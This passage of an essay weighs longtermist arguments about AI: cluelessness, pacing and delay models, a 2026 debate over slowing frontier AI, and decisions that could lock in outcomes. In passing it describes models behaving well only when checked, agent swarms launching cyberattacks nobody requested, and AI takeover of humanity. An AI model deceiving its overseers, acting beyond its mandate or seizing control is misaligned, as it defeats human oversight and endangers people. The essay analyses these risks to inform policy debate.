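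These points apply much more strongly to human settlers than to AI systems. New AI systems don't need parents, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly straight to distant galaxies instead of spreading from star to star. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates and acknowledges that their numbers might change very differently.

### When nobody can tell whether an effect is good

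A civilisation that lasts might keep moving between good and bad periods. Saving it would then have an enormous effect, but the average value of that effect would be near zero. Tarsney thinks this is improbable because the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly. If a society's values drift at random, with nothing pulling them back towards a fixed point, a small improvement now still raises their expected level at every later date.

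The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed a harder problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. One of those children might become a tyrant. But not helping is just as likely to lead to a tyrant, so these possibilities cancel out and leave the ordinary reason to help.

Other choices have predictable effects that point in opposite directions. Saving lives, for example, changes the size of the population, which might speed up invention or put more pressure on scarce resources. We have specific reasons to expect each effect, but no obvious way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. We can't assume that the effects cancel, because the evidence for them isn't symmetrical.

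Uncertainty about probabilities can leave unclear whether a choice's expected long-run effect is good or bad. Suppose a choice will make the future either ten units better or ten units worse. If the chance of the good outcome is exactly 51%, the expected gain is 0.2 units, which outweighs any effect on people now if the units are large enough. But if the evidence supports only a range from 45% to 60%, the expected effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1 unit to a gain of 2. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 units changes that range to between a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 2.1, so the expected effect could still be negative.

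Tarsney assumes that people can give every possibility a precise probability. He admits that his conclusion may be harder to defend without that assumption, especially if some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Suppose the outcomes people can foresee account for 40% of the probability, and a choice improves them by one unit on average. The choice does more harm than good if it makes the unforeseen outcomes worse by more than two thirds of a unit on average. A forecaster might be able to guess how often surprises happen but still have little idea whether today's choice will help when they do.

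Unforeseeable effects may not be evenly balanced between good and bad. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. They accept MacAskill's point that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. But people pursuing good things for themselves and their families can harm everyone else in the process.

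### A rule in an AI's governing document

Suppose an AI company writes a rule into the document that governs its models: never help anyone overturn the result of a fair election. The rule has an obvious benefit in the next few years, because a general planning a coup would lose a very capable assistant. To call its effect over the next million years good, the company would need to know much more:

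1. Whether training will give the AI the rule its authors meant, or only teach it to behave well when someone is checking.
2. Whether later models will keep the rule, and whether other companies would have adopted it soon anyway.
3. What a fair election will mean once software minds can vote and make a billion copies of themselves.
4. Whether the rule will mostly stop coups or mostly protect elected governments that later become tyrannies.
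5. Whether it will cost the company so many customers that a rival without such a rule builds the most powerful AI.
6. Whose interests count in judging the result, including those of the AI systems themselves.

Tests and experience could answer some of these questions fairly soon. Researchers can check whether a model obeys the rule under pressure, and the company will find out whether its customers leave. But no experiment today can show how elections will work in a society of minds that copy themselves.

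There is still some reason to expect the rule to do more good than harm. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. This is evidence about the people the rule would stop, and it doesn't require forecasting the next million years. It supports the general aim of preventing coups better than it supports any exact wording of the rule, since a small change in how it defines an election could matter greatly later.

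### Whether the same doubt applies to AI takeover

Some longtermists think extinction is the only outcome whose long-run value we can predict. They accept that a future with a civilisation is better than an empty one, but doubt that anyone can tell which civilisations would be better. MacAskill replies that this view also removes the standard long-run reason for preventing an AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. To call the takeover bad in the long run, we have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours.

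Even the long-run effect of human extinction depends on what would happen afterwards. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, the region would have only a 25% chance of staying empty, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here.

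MacAskill then asks why we should trust our judgement when comparing an AI civilisation with a human one, but not when comparing a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. In both comparisons, an event this century affects the quality of a civilisation that will exist either way.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats takeover as predictably bad but dismisses every other judgement about the quality of the future. It doesn't show that any of those judgements is reliable. A consistent sceptic could accept that the long-run effect of a takeover is unknown and still want to prevent one because it might kill or disempower eight billion people, which is a strong enough reason without a long-run forecast.

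We also have more evidence for some comparisons than for others. If a takeover happened because training had failed, the AI would have goals that no person had chosen or examined. People therefore have some reason to expect that its civilisation would lack much of what they value, although it might turn out better than they feared. Futures under human control could also differ enormously in value, but we can't tell from that alone which ones are better. The long-run effect of a choice seems easiest to predict when the choice prevents extinction or a takeover by an AI with accidental goals, harder when it decides which country leads, and hardest when it settles the exact wording of a rule.

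## What this implies for decisions about AI now

If advanced AI could determine how people use most reachable resources, the most basic decision about it today is how fast to build it. More galaxies become unreachable the longer people wait, which looks like a reason to hurry.

### What a delay costs the long-run future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the cost of settling space later than we could. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain 10^13 stars, and assumed that computers built around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once:

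10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

Each century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

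Galaxies become unreachable slowly enough to allow an even longer delay. The number of reachable galaxies falls by about one part in five billion a year, so a 1% loss takes 50 million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than one in five billion.

Lost galaxies are only a small part of the expected loss from delay, because something other than AI might destroy civilisation during the wait. Natural disasters alone have roughly a one in a million chance of destroying it each year, which is 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost each year. If advanced AI would end that danger, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about 10,000 years of delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers bring the total to 0.1% a year, the same cut is worth only about ten years. Bostrom's conclusion still holds for the delays now under discussion,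 but his figure of 10 million years holds only if civilisation is otherwise extremely safe.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up while launch is delayed. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

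### When people alive now count most

Many people don't think it is a loss if someone is never born. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Delaying AI then looks much worse, because people die while waiting for the medicine it might bring.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also supposes that superintelligent AI would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises average life expectancy as long as:

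(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But it compares launching now with never launching, and people could instead wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay in years:

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk if AI is launched today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying without and with the AI. If the formula gives a negative result, launching at once is best. The formula also works for a total utilitarian if m₀ is the share of the future's value lost per year of waiting and m₁ is zero.

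Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year:

| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, counting only lost galaxies | 1 in 5 billion | 175 years |
| The same, adding natural disasters | 1 in a million | 94 years |
| The same, adding other dangers of 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 29 years |
| People alive now, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
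| People alive now, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 8 months |

The last two rows differ because Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year. By his own figure, about 170,000 people die each day, or only about 0.75% of the population each year. Most people are too young to be at much risk of dying soon, so his model overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold. At the actual rate, even people who care only about those alive now should be willing to wait about a decade in this example. But if the risk started at 5%, they should launch immediately at either rate.

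The longest delays in the table depend on the assumption that safety work keeps making progress for a century or more. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system, and to slow down within a few years. In many versions of his model, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

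Adding up years of life also hides who gets them. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Someone who is old or seriously ill also gains more from speed than a healthy 20-year-old does. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speed abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. His fear suggests that people can oppose a rush to AGI for their own sake, without giving any weight to distant galaxies.

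### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used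 it to work on alignment. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their new models.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
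- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- The government could block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He considers it infeasible, and he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

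He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

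Forecasters expect most of these measures to cause a delay of much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of the effects of the six-week delay and the waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) proposes a different measure, which is to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

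| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one model's pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland), 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research (Lifland), 126 days for superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
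| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | About a year for the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Waiting periods also have little effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

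The delay might also achieve more than pushing back dangerous AI by two or three days. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says its main purpose was to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Six weeks of work on those could help even if dangerous AI arrived on almost the same date. If AGI would otherwise have saved everyone who dies in three days, the delay would lead to about 510,000 deaths. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 16,000 would make up for that. A commenter on the same post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been ready to move on to later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check this, which is one reason their access matters.

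Some critics oppose new controls altogether. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would rather make companies pay for harm through product liability than require official approval of their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump has warned that tighter rules could help China take the lead (Open Magazine, *AI’s Brake War*).

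An advantage of liability is that no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous. But it can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would cause far more damage than it could pay for, or one that would leave nobody alive to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

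Others object to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Lifland and his colleagues think Amodei's plan is too weak. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might be able to slow down alone. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, the country's lead over China is far too short, and only an international agreement could provide the time.

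### Decisions that could set a path

Speed matters for the long run mainly because it affects what people have time to decide. Four kinds of decision could have lasting effects:

| Decision | How it could last | How reversible it is today | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules written into AI systems | AI systems pass them on to the successors they build | Developers can retrain or withdraw most models | AI companies, within the law |
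| Who controls the most capable systems | The leader uses loyal AI to outgrow or disarm rivals | Leads are short, and governments can still intervene | Companies, investors and governments |
| International agreements | AI systems inspect and enforce them | Governments can withdraw | Mainly the United States and China |
| Rules for claiming space | The first owners can defend what they hold | Nobody has claimed another star system | Governments, and later anyone able to launch probes |

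Companies can rewrite an AI's rules today because people still decide how to train each new model. If AI systems built their own successors without human involvement, a mistaken goal could pass through several generations before anybody noticed. A waiting period would therefore be useful even if it barely delayed superintelligence, as long as people used it to check each generation before it built the next. A company also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), because anyone can keep a copy.

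Control of the most capable systems could still change hands. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger lead in capability. A rival can also catch up by stealing the best model's weights instead of doing the research.

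Countries can easily leave international agreements at present, so the agreements offer weak protection, but a bad one does limited damage. Automatic enforcement would strengthen that protection but also increase the damage a bad agreement could do. If two governments gave AI systems the power to enforce a treaty and neither could switch those systems off, the governments would have to be confident that they would never need to amend it. They could reduce the danger by including an amendment procedure in the terms the systems enforce.

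Rules for space are the least urgent and, partly for that reason, perhaps the easiest to agree on. The other decisions are already under way, and companies are making many of them without asking anyone else.

### Settling good rules early

The best argument for settling rules now is that if cautious people don't, the first group able to impose its goals will, and that group may not share their doubts. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will win, because a country that might come second has good reason to accept limits on whoever comes first. The winner will have much less reason to accept them afterwards.

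Early rules may contain the mistakes of the people who write them, so there is a much stronger case for a few broad prohibitions, such as never using AI to seize power, than for a complete plan for society.

### Keeping options open

The main alternative is to prevent irreversible decisions until people understand more. Ord's *The Precipice* suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then hold a long reflection, and only then act on its conclusions. The reflection could last centuries while ordinary life went on.

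Estimates of astronomical waste give a strong argument for taking time to reflect before choosing humanity's long-run goals. A century of reflection would put about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. That loss would be worth it if reflection raised humanity's chance of choosing the right goals by more than the same fraction. The main drawback is the risk that a disaster or tyrant would end the reflection early.

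Expiry dates and regular reviews apply the same idea to ordinary rules. If a rule lapses unless people renew it every ten years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the rule has only about a 35% chance of still being in force after the tenth review. Expiry dates are useful for emergency powers and experimental regulations, but they would be dangerous for a ban on coups. If a restriction on AI training lapses automatically, companies only have to block its renewal, whereas if their permission to train lapses, they have to persuade somebody to renew it.

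The main objection is that keeping options open would itself require lasting enforcement. A single group that built an uncontrolled superintelligence or launched probes towards other galaxies could end the reflection for everyone. Preventing this for centuries would take an authority powerful enough to stop every such group, and that authority might decide to keep its power. An expiry date on its mandate would not help if nobody else was strong enough to enforce it.

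Bostrom similarly worries that the system enforcing an AI pause could lead towards totalitarian rule, or that a short pause could become permanent. He compares the second problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each generation might postpone AGI again.

Several powers could share enforcement, inspect one another, and forbid only irreversible steps. This would make abuse less likely, but the prohibition would still have to last. Keeping options open therefore means locking in a procedure while leaving the goals undecided. That seems much better to me than locking in the goals, as long as the procedure includes a way to replace the people who run it.

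### Working on present harms

Someone who thinks the long-run effects are too uncertain to act on can work on the harm AI does now or may do within a few years. The best argument for this is that people can find out whether their work succeeded. A security team can count the attacks that got through and change its methods, but nobody can check whether a rule adopted now improved life a million years later. Another argument is that the people harmed today already exist and can say what they need.

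AI could cause serious harm in the near term. Amodei feared in September that within 6–12 months, a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Preventing that would be worthwhile even if the world were certain to end in 50 years for some other reason.

Decisions about AI can have lasting effects even when the people making them consider only the near term. A government that judged every AI contract only by its results over the next five years might gradually hand control of its army and police to AI systems loyal to one office. Each contract could look sensible even though nobody had considered whether later governments could reverse it.

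### Which measures need the long-run argument

Many measures are reasonable whether or not AI will settle the long-run future:

| Measure | What people alive now would gain | Does it need the long-run argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether AI systems pursue the intended goals | Fewer attacks and a lower risk of takeover | No |
| Putting outside evaluators in AI companies | A way to check companies' promises | No |
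| Protecting powerful models from theft | Less misuse by criminals and hostile states | No |
| Stopping anyone from using AI to seize power | Protection from tyranny | No |
| Slowing AI by months or a few years | Safer AI, if developers use the time well | No, if the risk is high enough |
| Slowing AI by many decades | Little, since most would die before it arrived | Mostly |
| Holding a long reflection for centuries | Almost nothing | Yes |
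| Making rules for distant galaxies | Almost nothing | Yes |

The long-run argument still affects how far to take measures that everyone has reason to support. In the earlier example, where safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, at the actual death rate people who care only about those alive now should launch AGI once the risk falls to about 6%. Total utilitarians who count natural disasters as the only other danger should wait until it falls to about one in 100,000. Both groups would fund the same tests but disagree about when the results were good enough to launch.

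A centuries-long reflection would require governments to restrain everyone on Earth, so it needs a strong long-run argument to justify it. MacAskill's proposed treaty clause on travel beyond the solar system also depends almost entirely on that argument, but it would impose almost no burden today. Even someone who gives the long-run argument only a small chance of being right could reasonably support the clause, provided that later governments could amend it.
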